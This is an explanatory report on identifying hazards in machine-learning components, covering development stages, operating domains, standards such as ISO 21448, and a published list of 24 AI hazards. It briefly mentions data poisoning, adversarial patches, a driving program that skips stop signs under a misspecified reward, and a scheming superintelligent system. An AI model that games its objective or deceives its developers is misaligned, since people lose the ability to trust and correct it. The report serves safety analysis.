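# Identifying AI hazards early in development: root causes, hazard lists, and how hazards differ from failures

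## How machine-learning components are built, and where hazard analysis comes in

In hazard identification, a part of safety engineering, analysts look for what could make a system cause harm before anything goes wrong. Designers of weapons, aircraft and industrial machines have long checked their products against written lists of known hazards during design. These older lists do not cover many causes of trouble in machine-learning components, such as the software that finds pedestrians in a car's camera images. Those causes can lie in the choice of data, the labels people attached to it, or the way developers tested the result. Engineers have therefore begun to compile lists of AI hazards, which are root causes in the development or nature of an AI component that can stop it from doing what it is meant to do.

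### From labelled examples to a working component

In ordinary programming, a person writes the rules the computer follows. To build a machine-learning component, developers instead choose a general mathematical form, called the model, and a training program fits it to data. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) describes the result as a program that can complete a task although nobody wrote exact instructions for it in advance.

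In supervised learning, each example carries a label, which is the answer the component ought to give. Ellis and colleagues illustrate this with a neural network that reads handwritten digits, where each example is an image labelled from 0 to 9. In each round of training, the program applies the model to some of the images and computes the loss, a number that grows with the disagreement between the model's outputs and the labels. It then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it, often millions of them) slightly to reduce the loss. After many rounds, the outputs mostly agree with the labels. Only the labels determine what counts as a seven during training. If the people who labelled the images marked a batch of sevens as ones, a network that reproduces the mistake gets a lower loss than one that does not.

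A model with enough parameters can fit its training examples closely and still do badly on new ones, which is called overfitting. Developers therefore divide the labelled data before they begin. They fit the parameters on the training set, use the validation set to compare versions of the model and settle choices such as when to stop training, and leave the test set alone until the end. The test score is their estimate of how the component will do on new data. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023), a framework from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, treats this separation as the basis of quality assurance, because a team that trains on its test data no longer has an independent check. A team can also weaken that check without training on the test data. If it trains forty versions and keeps whichever scores best on the test set, it has used the test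 set for development, and part of the winner's lead is probably luck.

Even a good test score may not show how a component will perform in use, because the test images usually come from the same collection as the training images and share its gaps and labelling habits. If every picture in the collection dates from summer, the test cannot show what happens in snow. Ellis and colleagues warn that relying on test-set accuracy can lead to overconfidence because it assumes that most future data will be like the data already collected. Once the component is in use, its inputs arrive without labels, so errors can go unnoticed unless someone has built a way to catch them.

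### Five stages, from scoping to maintenance

Published accounts of this process differ mostly in how many stages they divide it into. Schnitzer and colleagues drew on several of these accounts and settled on five stages.

| Stage | What the developers do | A cause of trouble that can enter here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide what the component is for, where it will work and how good it has to be | Performance targets that do not reflect the real task |
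| 2. Data collection and preparation | Gather, clean, label and split the data | Wrong labels |
| 3. Modelling | Choose a type of model and train it | Overfitting |
| 4. Evaluation and deployment | Run the final tests and put the component into its real surroundings | Real inputs that differ from the test set |
| 5. Monitoring and maintenance | Watch the component in use, repair it, retrain it | Data drift: inputs that move away from the training data over time |

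Schnitzer and colleagues separated data work from modelling because so many hazards arise in it. Ellis and colleagues, who sort assurance methods into development, acquisition and sustainment, have no phase for data. Schnitzer and colleagues also combined evaluation and deployment, which some other schemes keep separate, reasoning that developers evaluate continuously anyway and that any remaining problems tend to surface in the last evaluation before release.

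A hazard can belong to more than one stage. A developer who misunderstands the data may make mistakes both in preparing it and in building the model. One symptom can also have several possible causes. Researchers have found that standard pedestrian detectors detect lighter-skinned people better than darker-skinned people. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that the training data may be biased because of how people collected or prepared it, but that the cause may equally lie in the modelling stage, in the loss function or performance measure the developers chose. Someone who sees only the finished detector's errors will struggle to tell these causes apart.

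### The operational design domain

The scoping stage defines the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which a system is meant to work, and later stages rely heavily on it. The term comes from automated driving, where an ODD for a shuttle bus might specify a few streets, a top speed of 30 km/h, daylight, and no snow. Schnitzer and colleagues note that an inadequate ODD hampers both testing and the detection of inputs unlike the training data. Testers need to know which conditions to sample, and an alarm can detect that the bus has left its domain only if the domain's limits are stated. Data collectors also depend on the ODD because it is the closest thing they have to a list of what to collect.

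An ODD defines the operating conditions but not the correct behaviour within them, which nobody can specify completely for a learned component. Engineers cannot define in pixel values what every pedestrian looks like. If they could, they would write an ordinary program and training would be unnecessary. Training examples replace the missing specification, but they are always a tiny sample of the possible inputs. Even a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, can take 256^784 forms, or about 10^1888. Nearly all of these are meaningless noise, but the rest still far outnumber the images a team could collect. Ellis and colleagues conclude that vehicles and robots will probably meet situations in operation that never occurred in training, and will still have to act.

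A hazard analyst can check a conventional machine's design against its specification, part by part. For a learned component, the analyst has a partial specification, a large body of data, and a set of parameters that people cannot read as rules. Much of the analysis therefore has to examine the development process, including how the team defined the boundaries of the domain, who labelled the data, and whether the test set stayed untouched.

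### Preliminary hazard lists, hazard analysis and the hazard log

AI hazard lists are modeled on preliminary hazard analysis. The American military standard *MIL-STD-882A* (1977) had a section on this method, and the current version, the US Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), still includes it.

Early hazard analysis has two steps with similar names. At the concept stage, a team draws up a preliminary hazard list, which simply names the things about a planned system that might lead to harm. In the preliminary hazard analysis, the team then works out what accident each item could lead to, how it could happen, and how serious it would be. For a vehicle with a hydraulic arm, the list might include "high-pressure fluid", and the analysis would add that a hose could burst during maintenance and injure a technician. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes the same order.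 Hazards generally go onto a preliminary list first, and analysts then group those that are functionally equivalent and add the consequences before they assess the risk.

*Preliminary Hazard Identification and Analysis* (ASEMS, 2022), part of the UK Ministry of Defence's online guidance on safety, combines the two steps in one exercise. A group of experts reviews how users intend to use the system, since little else may exist at that point. They hold a structured brainstorm about what could go wrong, using checklists and the accident history of similar systems. The results help set the first safety requirements and can rule out design options before anyone has spent money on them.

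The guidance advises against using a checklist as the only method, except for standard installations whose hazards others have already studied in detail. Checklists are also much less useful when people apply them narrowly or have only a vague understanding of the system. The general checklist in the same document shows why engineers wanted something new for machine learning. It includes flammable substances, lasers, insect damage and enemy action. Its threats to programmable electronics include viruses, security breaches and electromagnetic interference, but nothing in the checklist would prompt a team to ask who labelled the training data.

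The team records its findings in a hazard log. The preliminary analysis is in principle done only once, but the Ministry's guidance describes the log as a live document that engineers update with each later analysis. The equivalent in the American standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, is a hazard tracking system, which must contain at least eighteen items of data. These include the hazard and its causal factor, the possible mishap, the initial and target risk, the measures against the hazard, the method of verifying those measures, and who accepted any remaining risk. An outsider can later use these entries to check that someone dealt with a hazard, and how.

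### The machinery hazard list

Schnitzer and colleagues point to European machinery law for a hazard list that covers a whole industrial sector, and they present their own list as a transfer of that idea to AI. They cite Annex I of the Machinery Directive, 2006/42/EC. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) repeals the directive with effect from 20 January 2027, and from that date the applicable list is in Annex III of the Regulation. The Regulation's own Annex I instead lists the categories of machinery that must go through particular conformity assessment procedures.

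Under Annex III, the manufacturer first determines the limits of the machine, including reasonably foreseeable misuse, then identifies the hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, and eliminates or reduces them. The annex then lists hazards. One section covers mechanical risks: a machine that tips over, parts that break up in use, falling or ejected objects, sharp edges, moving parts, and parts that drift after they have stopped. Another adds sixteen headings, including static electricity, extreme temperatures, noise, lightning, and a person trapped inside the machine. Most headings also state what the manufacturer must do about the hazard. For example, the manufacturer must design the machine so that nobody can be trapped inside or, if that is impossible, provide a way to call for help.

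A duty applies only where the corresponding hazard exists for the machine, but the manufacturer has to examine the whole annex to find out which hazards those are. The maker of a hand-cranked hoist, for example, may skip the duties on laser radiation, but only after checking that they don't apply. AI hazard lists borrow this arrangement, in that a team reads through a long general catalogue and keeps the entries relevant to its own case. Unlike a sharp edge on a machine, which can cut somebody directly, an AI hazard such as a wrong label injures nobody until a model has learned from it and a larger system has acted on the model's output.

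EU law is starting to combine the two kinds of list. An amending regulation adopted in July 2026 requires the European Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI systems to Annex III, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

### Why the timing matters

Under the Ministry of Defence procedure, hazard analysis starts at the concept stage because hazards found later in a project may be harder to eliminate or mitigate. Schnitzer and colleagues likewise want developers to deal with each AI hazard at the earliest possible stage. Neither document includes measurements of the consequences of late discovery, so the argument rests on the order in which the work happens.

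Suppose that the scoping document for a pedestrian detector leaves out night driving, although the car will drive at night. If someone notices during scoping, the team can add a sentence to the document. After training, the team would have to collect night images, label them, divide them among the three data sets, train again, and repeat the daytime tests, because retraining can change how the model handles any input. Similarly, Schnitzer and colleagues describe how retraining to improve robustness (the stability of a model's outputs under small changes to the input) can lower overall accuracy, so developers must re-check results they had already accepted.

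The effort this takes surely varies. A small model with cheap data may take an afternoon to retrain, while collecting images from test drives can take much more time and money. Schnitzer and colleagues mention cases in which extra data is too expensive, so developers have to use a different remedy, such as changing the loss function. More data also may not help. Ellis and colleagues distinguish uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge, which further data can reduce, from variation in the thing itself, as in the toss of a fair coin, which it cannot. If a camera's images at dusk do not contain enough information to tell a person from a post, retraining on more of them will not fix the problem. The team needs another sensor or a narrower ODD, both of which are scoping decisions.

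Some hazards cannot be observed at the start of development, because a model's robustness cannot be measured before the model exists and data drift begins only after release. A team can still anticipate them early. For a component that detects faults in power grids, Schnitzer and colleagues reasoned that differences in temperature and humidity between grid locations would alter the input data. They proposed retraining the component with local data before moving it to a new grid, and periodically comparing the training data with samples from operation to catch unforeseen shifts.

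## How a hazard differs from a failure and from harm

Hazard analysts need separate words for a gap in the training images, a detector that misses a pedestrian, and an injury to the pedestrian. Standards bodies have defined such words, but not always in the same way, and writers on AI have since added their own meanings.

### Harm, hazard and risk

The most general definitions come from *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote it for committees that draft safety standards. The guide defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm. On a wet staircase, the water is the hazard, a slip is the hazardous event, and a broken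 wrist is the harm.

This definition of harm leaves out damage to people's rights, which writers on AI usually include. Schnitzer and colleagues, for example, describe a CV-screening program that must not discriminate by gender. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, add that safety engineers increasingly count some psychological harm too.

Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. According to ISO/IEC Guide 51, the probability depends on people's exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm. Closing a wet staircase reduces exposure, and a handrail helps people avoid a fall, but the steps are still wet. Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe product may still contain hazards.

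### Errors, faults and failures

Khlaaf (2023) points out in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that standards use the words error, fault and failure inconsistently. She follows ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, a vocabulary for systems and software engineering. An error is a wrong state of the system, or a human action that produces an incorrect result. A fault is the form an error takes in the software, such as a wrong line of code. A failure occurs when a system can no longer perform a required function, or cannot perform it within specified limits. A program can contain a fault for years without failing, because a fault causes a failure only when the program encounters it.

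One of Khlaaf's examples concerns the software that plans a self-driving car's movements. A calculation with too little numerical precision produces "Not a Number", the value computers use for an undefined result, which takes the place of the speed limit. In the terms above, the programmer's error was not allowing for this case, and the fault is the unprotected code. The failure occurs when the planning software no longer has a usable speed limit. The car may then accelerate uncontrollably, which is a hazard, but harm occurs only if it hits something.

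Engineers also separate random failures from systematic ones. A hardware part may fail at random because of wear or radiation, and testers can measure how often it fails. A systematic failure has a definite cause, which can be removed only by changing the design, the documentation or something similar. Software failures are systematic. Khlaaf gives the example of a race condition, in which two parts of a program wrongly use the same variable at the same time.

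A neural network that misreads a road sign is hard to fit into this scheme. Its code may all be correct, and nobody can identify a faulty parameter. It may not even be clear whether the network has failed, since failure depends on specified limits and a learned component never has a complete specification.

### Hazards without failures, and failures without hazards

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a distance from the vehicle ahead. If engineers specify that distance incompletely, the system can follow its specification exactly and still drive too close. ISO 21448, a standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles, gives this example (ISO, 2022). If the driver ahead brakes hard, there may be a collision even though nothing in the car has broken.

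A system can also fail without creating a hazard. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) describes a car with automatic emergency braking, travelling at 30 km/h, that does not detect a pedestrian 500 metres away. This is a failure only if the specification requires detection at that distance. The car needs a minute to reach the pedestrian at that speed, and its camera will take many more images on the way. The usual performance measures still count this miss the same as missing a person directly in front of the car. There would be a hazard if the detector kept missing the pedestrian in image after image as the car approached.

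ISO 26262, the older safety standard for car electronics, covers the broken part but not the badly specified cruise control. Its vocabulary volume, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), restricts the standard to hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction. The newer ISO 21448 adopts the older definition of a hazard but replaces the word "malfunctioning" with "hazardous", so a hazard is a potential source of harm that results from hazardous behaviour of the vehicle, whether or not anything has malfunctioned. ISO is revising the older vocabulary, and the comment period on a working draft closed in March 2026.

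ISO acknowledges that an incomplete specification or a weak detector could be considered a systematic fault, but it keeps a separate standard for these cases because the remedies differ. The ISO 26262 series covers departures from an intended function that is assumed to be safe, so its methods give engineers little help when the intended function itself is unsafe.

### From an unfamiliar stop sign to a collision

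ISO 21448 contains a cause-and-effect model that runs from a weakness in a component to harm on the road. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) adds an earlier step, the safety concern, and lists fourteen such concerns. The paper illustrates the model with a car whose neural network encounters a new kind of stop sign. The paper's example ends with the car not stopping, so this report adds a cyclist to extend the example to harm.

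| Link | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety concern | A source of functional insufficiencies in a neural network | The developers did not train the network on signs like this one |
| Functional insufficiency | A gap in the specification, or a limit to what the component can do | The network cannot reliably interpret unfamiliar signs |
| Triggering condition | A condition in the driving situation that activates the insufficiency | The car approaches the new sign |
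| Output insufficiency | An inadequate output from one component | The network does not recognise the sign |
| Hazardous behaviour | Dangerous behaviour of the whole vehicle | The car does not stop |
| Harm | Injury or damage | The car hits a cyclist who is crossing |

ISO 21448 distinguishes two kinds of functional insufficiency. If nobody included the new sign in the specification, the car has an insufficiency of specification. If the specification covers the sign but the network cannot recognise it well enough, the car has a performance insufficiency. In the first case, someone has to amend the specification before anyone will think of collecting images of the sign, while in the second the team already knows it needs them.

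Under the standard's definitions, a weakness is a functional insufficiency only if it contributes to hazardous behaviour, or to the system's inability to cope with foreseeable misuse. Until someone has established this, ISO allows the term "potential functional insufficiency". Early in development, there is no vehicle to observe, so most weaknesses that analysts record will be potential functional insufficiencies.

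An output insufficiency need not lead to hazardous behaviour. If the network mistakes the new sign for another sign that also requires drivers to stop, the car still stops and the wrong label does no harm, as Abrecht and colleagues point out. But the weakness remains, and the same network might take the next unfamiliar sign for an advertisement. A network may also happen to be right about something it has never seen, so Abrecht and colleagues describe safety concerns as making wrong outputs more likely.

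Other components can prevent the hazardous behaviour too. Suppose the car carries a map that marks every junction with a stop sign. It will then fail to stop only if the network misses the sign and the map is out of date. ISO calls this kind of weakness in the network a multiple-point functional insufficiency, because it leads to hazardous behaviour only together with a weakness elsewhere. In a car without the map, the same weakness is a single-point functional insufficiency. An analyst who examines only the network cannot tell which kind of insufficiency it has.

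Whether hazardous behaviour leads to harm also depends on the situation and people's ability to control it. A car that passes a stop sign at an empty junction injures nobody, and an attentive driver may brake in time. ISO treats both as contributing factors and reserves the word "source" for the hazard. In its example, a highway assistant steers the car while a camera checks that the driver is paying attention. Harm occurs only if one condition makes the assistant steer wrongly, another makes the camera fail to detect the driver's inattention, and the driver is inattentive at that moment.

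Multiplication shows how the links combine. Suppose that a car meets an unfamiliar stop sign at 1 junction in 10,000, that the network misreads half of these signs, that the car drives on after four-fifths of the misreadings, and that this leads to a collision 1 time in 20. The probability of a collision is then

0.0001 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.000002,

or two per million junctions. Better training data that cut the misreadings from one in two to one in twenty would reduce the result to two per ten million. A good map could achieve the same by lowering the third factor, with no change to the network. These figures are invented, and real ones are hard to obtain. Khlaaf regards estimating the probability of failures in AI systems as an open problem.

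A car can miss a stop sign for quite different reasons. In another example from Abrecht and colleagues, someone has placed an adversarial patch in the scene, a pattern designed to mislead neural networks. The safety concern is brittleness, meaning that small or odd changes to an image can change the network's output, and one remedy is to train the network on such attacks. ISO gives a third example, in which a driver in a town switches on a function intended for highways, and the car does not react to a stop sign. More pictures of signs or training against patches would do little to prevent this, but blocking the function off the highway might. Abrecht and colleagues argue from such cases that engineers have to find the concern behind a wrong output, not just correct the output.

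The patch is also a borderline case for the standard. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and refers attacks on a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to another standard, ISO/SAE 21434. Somebody put the sticker on the signpost on purpose, but did not break into the car's computers to do it. The multiplication above also works badly for the patch, because an attacker chooses the junction, so the first factor is no longer a matter of chance.

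### What different authors call a hazard

In the two car standards, the hazard comes near the end of this chain, at the level of the vehicle, but Schnitzer and colleagues place it at the beginning. They considered the ISO 26262 definition appropriate for cars, where risk usually comes from malfunctioning subsystems, but not directly suitable for AI. Because an AI system is hard to evaluate directly in operation, they focused on its development and defined AI hazards as the underlying causes of its inability to maintain its intended functionality.

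"Hazard" has three other common uses. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that starts from losses and works back to their causes, a hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. Qi and colleagues (2022), who adapted the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to learning components, use "latent hazard" for a problem inside the development process or the model. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI hazard as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident, in which harm occurs.

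| Usage | What "hazard" refers to | The stop-sign case |
|---|---|---|
| Schnitzer and colleagues | A root cause in the development or nature of the AI | The training data contain no signs like the new one |
| Qi and colleagues | A latent problem in the process or the model, which can cause harm only through the rest of the system | The same gap in the data, or the network's resulting weakness with unfamiliar signs |
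| ISO 26262 | A potential source of harm that a malfunction causes | None, if every part works as built; a broken camera that kept the car from stopping could create one |
| ISO 21448 | A potential source of harm that the vehicle's hazardous behaviour causes | The danger that arises when the car does not stop |
| STPA | A state of the whole system | The car is not braking for a stop sign |
| OECD | An event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident | The car drives past the sign, and nobody happens to be crossing |

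The meaning a team chooses for "hazard" affects when it can declare one closed. In Schnitzer and colleagues' sense, the hazard is closed once the developers have added images of the new sign and confirmed that the network recognises it. The STPA hazard is still open, because a patch, a dirty lens or a worn brake could also leave the car moving through the junction. Comparing the lengths of two hazard lists is also a poor way to judge which is more thorough, because one system hazard may have dozens of root causes, and one root cause, such as careless labelling, may contribute to several system hazards.

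The OECD's meaning of "hazard" is the least useful for early work, because an event has to happen, or at least become visible, before anyone can record it. It is better suited to collecting reports from the field. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) mentions the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor as a reference for events that might recur, but cautions that such databases tend to contain what attracted public attention. A development team can avoid most of the confusion by recording cause and hazard separately, as the American military standard requires in its hazard tracking system.

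### Khlaaf's case against component reliability

Khlaaf, who wrote her paper at the security company Trail of Bits, argues that a team cannot make a system safe just by making each component reliable, even if hazards are root causes inside components. She also criticises AI researchers for adopting methods from hardware safety without the assumptions behind them.

Khlaaf mainly criticizes failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers ask how each part of a design could fail and what would follow. This works well for electrical and mechanical parts, which have clear functions and a measurable average time between failures. Software does not wear out, and its failures come from its design. For machine learning, she adds, the design determines only how a model learns, not what it will learn. Because FMEA focuses on the failure of parts, it also misses problems that arise when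 parts that all work interact.

A small calculation supports her point about the difference between random and systematic failures. If two sensors each fail randomly and independently once in a thousand hours of use, both will fail in the same hour about once in a million hours. Suppose instead that a network misreads one stop sign in a thousand, and engineers install a second copy as a backup. Given the same image, both copies make the same mistake, so the rate is still one in a thousand. The ISO 26262 term for this is common cause failure. Hardware engineers have long guarded against it, and it is the normal case with copied software.

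Khlaaf also objects to equating safety with a system doing what its makers intend. She contrasts two requirements for a self-driving car. The first is that it moves into the appropriate lane for an approaching turn. The second is that it does not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user travelling at a legal speed to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could meet the first requirement every time and still cut somebody off at each turn. A system can cause this sort of harm while meeting its specification, and only an analysis that starts with the people around the car is likely to reveal it.

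Schnitzer and colleagues define an AI hazard as a cause of the system's inability to maintain its intended functionality. On a literal reading, there is no AI hazard when a system causes harm by working as intended. They partly avoid this problem by extending the term to fairness and other aims beyond accuracy, and by looking for hazards in scoping as well as in data and modelling. But this helps only if someone thinks of the harm while deciding what the system is for.

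They would answer the rest of the critique by arguing that causes need to be found early. A system-level analysis may show that the car must not drive past stop signs, but developers can't act on that without knowing why it might. The reasons lie in the data, the labels and the training, which are easiest to change before the vehicle is built. Abrecht and colleagues add that engineers can reuse a list of safety concerns across projects, whereas remedies usually depend on the particular system and task.

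Khlaaf gives three sample entries to show how a system-level hazard analysis should look. In one, the hazard is that a dataset does not properly identify or represent some groups of people. The triggering event is the use of a skin-cancer classifier on non-white skin, and the possible effect is a greater risk of missed cancers. This hazard is a component-level root cause of the kind that Schnitzer and colleagues collect. Khlaaf evidently does not object to recording such causes, provided that the record connects them to a use and a harm. She criticizes catalogues of AI risks for lacking this connection, since in her view they do not show how the harms apply to particular systems or how likely they are.

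In the cruise-control example, an engineer could inspect every sensor and every line of code and find no fault, because the mistake is in the required distance. Component-level analysis can also overstate a weakness, as with the pedestrian 500 metres away or the sign mistaken for another stop sign. Khlaaf is therefore right that a reliable component does not make a safe system. Her argument against FMEA carries less weight against AI hazard lists, however, because a gap in the training data is a design flaw rather than a random breakdown. A list of root causes can be used to look for the systematic problems that she says hardware methods overlook, but it cannot rank them, because their importance depends on the rest of the system.

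### Whether a mis-specified goal is a hazard

In 2026, two groups writing about the most capable general-purpose AI systems gave opposite answers to a question that follows from these definitions. Goal misspecification occurs when developers give a system an objective that does not match what they want. For example, they might reward a driving program for short journeys and forget to penalise it for rolling through stop signs. The program could then recognise every stop sign and still not stop.

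Feakins and colleagues at the University of York call it well established that goal misspecification is a hazard. They say this while criticizing safety cases for advanced AI, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Some of these safety cases cover only catastrophes, with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a wrong goal becomes a hazardous event only when it causes harm on that scale, or only in a superintelligent system that is deliberately scheming, and who decides.

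Ziosi and colleagues use "risk source" for anything that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination. Hazards are the risk sources with an inherent property, condition or state that can cause harm once something activates it, such as high voltage or a pathogen. Ziosi and colleagues class mis-specified objectives, poor data quality and unclear decision authority as risk sources but not hazards. These are not harmful in themselves but create risk through the way a system is built, informed or organised.

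Feakins and colleagues adopt the definitions in Guide 51, under which a hazard is a potential source of harm. A wrong goal plainly fits that definition, so it is natural to count it as a hazard, as they do. The definitions also settle part of their question about thresholds. A hazardous event is any event that can cause harm, however slight, and analysts consider the number of deaths only later, as severity, when they assess the risk. A safety case may reasonably cover only catastrophes, but that choice does not change what counts as a hazard.

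The line Ziosi and colleagues draw between hazards and other risk sources is hard to apply to software, which rarely injures anyone except through something else. The narrower definition has some appeal because a wrong goal in a simulator endangers nobody, but neither does high voltage in a sealed cable until someone cuts into it. Ziosi and colleagues also allow a hazard to be a "condition or a state", so one could argue that a wrong goal in a car on a public road qualifies.

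If applied consistently, the distinction Ziosi and colleagues draw would also mean that much of what Schnitzer and colleagues list, beginning with faulty training data, is not a hazard. A team would still need to look for these things, since Ziosi and colleagues want risk identification to cover every kind of risk source. Under ISO 21448, which offers a third classification, the missing penalty for rolling through stop signs would be an insufficiency of specification, and the hazard would arise when the car reached a junction and did not stop.

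## A list of 24 AI hazards and how it is classified

Schnitzer and colleagues published a list of 24 AI hazards along with their definition of the term. Each hazard is a root cause, such as wrong labels, an unsuitable model, or inputs that change after release. Each entry has a short description and three tags that indicate when to act on the hazard, how to assess it, and who should do so.

### How the authors compiled the list

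Schnitzer and colleagues wanted a list that would apply to every kind of AI system, so they searched publications from several sectors, including driving and healthcare, and research on safety, ethics and security. Their 24 entries draw on 21 publications. They cite *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (Steimers and Schneider, 2022) for nine entries and a paper by Willers and colleagues on deep learning in safety-critical perception for eight. Steimers and Schneider, who work at a German institute for occupational safety, compared machine learning with ordinary software and reviewed research on trustworthy AI to find new sources of risk. Other sources are much narrower, such as a study of label errors in the classification of earthquake damage.

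The paper does not explain how its authors searched for these publications or decided what to leave out, so another team could not expect to produce the same 24 entries.

Schnitzer and colleagues call the list preliminary. They based it on the needs of one industrial project, a neural network that detects faults in power grids, and say it therefore mainly covers deep neural networks (networks with many layers). They planned to extend it by studying more applications. The list has no entry for a badly designed reward in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards instead of labels. If a driving program rolled through stop signs because nobody penalised it for doing so, its developers would have to file the problem under "poor model design choices" or "inadequate planning of performance requirements".

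### Three tags for each hazard

The first tag shows in which of the five life-cycle stages, from scoping to maintenance, the hazard can arise, so the team knows when to look for it.

The second tag, the mode, describes how to assess and treat the hazard. Technical hazards have numerical measures and remedies, and a program can sometimes apply both automatically. Procedural hazards come from developers' decisions and actions. Developers can't measure numerically whether they chose a sensible type of model, so Schnitzer and colleagues suggest that they write down their reasons and have a second person review them.

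A computer can calculate numerical measures of socio-technical hazards too, but people must first make a social judgement about which measure is right. For example, a CV-screening program might be called fair if it invites applicants from two towns at equal rates, or if it invites exactly the qualified people. Suppose 100 people apply from each town, and 30 from the first and 50 from the second are qualified. If the program invites exactly the qualified people, the invitation rates are unequal. If it invites 40 from each town, the rates are equal, but at least ten qualified people from the second town are not invited.

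The third tag, the level, shows who should act on a hazard. Schnitzer and colleagues use "AI system" for the software and "AI application" for the software together with its hardware and surroundings, which for a self-driving car include the vehicle and the roads. The AI developer is mainly responsible for system-level hazards, while application-level hazards need a wider group that includes experts in the field of use.

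The table gives all 24 entries with their tags. The stage numbers stand for scoping (1), data collection and preparation (2), modelling (3), evaluation and deployment (4), and monitoring and maintenance (5).

| No. | AI hazard | What goes wrong | Stages | Mode | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inadequate specification of the ODD | The stated operating conditions are vague or incomplete | 1, 2, 4, 5 | Procedural | Application |
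| 2 | Inappropriate degree of automation | The application acts with too little human involvement | 1, 4, 5 | Procedural | Application |
| 3 | Inadequate planning of performance requirements | Targets or measures do not fit the real task | 1, 3, 4, 5 | Procedural | System |
| 4 | Insufficient development documentation | Nobody can trace what the team did and why | 1, 2, 3 | Procedural | System |
| 5 | Inappropriate degree of transparency to end users | Users misunderstand the system and may misuse it | 1, 4, 5 | Procedural | Application |
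| 6 | Missing hardware requirements | The hardware has too little computing power | 1, 4, 5 | Procedural | Application |
| 7 | Untrustworthy data source | The team relies on data of doubtful origin | 2 | Procedural | System |
| 8 | Lack of data understanding | Developers misjudge what the data contain | 2, 3 | Procedural | System |
| 9 | Discriminative data bias | Gaps or errors in the data disadvantage a group of people | 2 | Socio-technical | System |
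| 10 | Harm to users' data privacy | The data include personal information that needs protection | 2 | Socio-technical | System |
| 11 | Incorrect data labels | Examples carry wrong answers | 2 | Technical | System |
| 12 | Data poisoning | An attacker plants malicious examples in the training data | 2 | Technical | System |
| 13 | Insufficient data representation | The data do not cover the conditions of use | 2 | Technical | System |
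| 14 | Problems of synthetic data | Simulated data differ too much from real data | 2 | Technical | System |
| 15 | Inappropriate data splitting | Test data find their way into development | 2 | Procedural | System |
| 16 | Poor model design choices | Developers choose an unsuitable model | 1, 3 | Procedural | System |
| 17 | Over- and underfitting | The model follows the training data too closely or too loosely | 3 | Technical | System |
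| 18 | Lack of explainability | Nobody can see why the model gives its outputs | 3 | Socio-technical | System |
| 19 | Unreliability in corner cases | The model handles rare or ambiguous inputs badly | 3 | Technical | System |
| 20 | Lack of robustness | Small changes to the input alter the output greatly | 3 | Technical | System |
| 21 | Uncertainty concerns | The model gives no confidence level, or a misleading one | 3 | Technical | System |
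| 22 | Operational data issues | Real inputs differ from the test set at release | 4 | Technical | Application |
| 23 | Data drift | Inputs move away from the training data over time | 5 | Technical | System |
| 24 | Concept drift | The relationship between inputs and right answers changes | 5 | Technical | System |

Of the 24 hazards, eleven are technical, ten are procedural and three are socio-technical. Nineteen are at system level and five at application level. The data collection and preparation stage has the most hazards, with eleven, followed by modelling with nine. Scoping and monitoring have seven each, and the evaluation and deployment stage has six. The stage counts add up to 40 because eight hazards belong to more than one stage.

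All seven scoping hazards are procedural. During scoping, a team has no model to measure and perhaps no data, so its members identify hazards by questioning one another's decisions. Technical hazards first appear in the data stage.

### Gaps in the operating conditions and the data

Data collection, testing and the out-of-domain alarm all depend on the ODD, so a single omission from it, such as fog on a railway line, can affect all three. If the people responsible for them had worked independently, one of them might have noticed the omission.

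Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, examine this dependence in a real project to build a component that finds the track in camera images from a driverless regional train. They used the ODD to derive the conditions the component had to withstand, including sensor noise, poor light, bad weather, and dust or droplets on the lens. They admit it is difficult to show such a list is complete, and they want a separate search for conditions nobody has thought of.

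The damage wrong labels do depends on their pattern. If annotators, the people who label the images, miss one pedestrian in ten at random, about nine in ten examples of every kind of pedestrian are still labelled correctly, and the network can learn to detect them all. But if they miss the same number of people, always those half hidden behind parked cars, the network learns to ignore half-hidden people. If the same annotators also labelled the test set, a correct detection of such a person counts as a false alarm.

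Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues therefore aim to eliminate systematic label errors and keep random ones under control, though they regard the exact effect of wrong labels on a network as an open problem. Even careful annotators can make systematic errors if a label is not defined. In their railway example, nobody defined "track", so one annotator marks only the metal rails while another marks the whole track structure.

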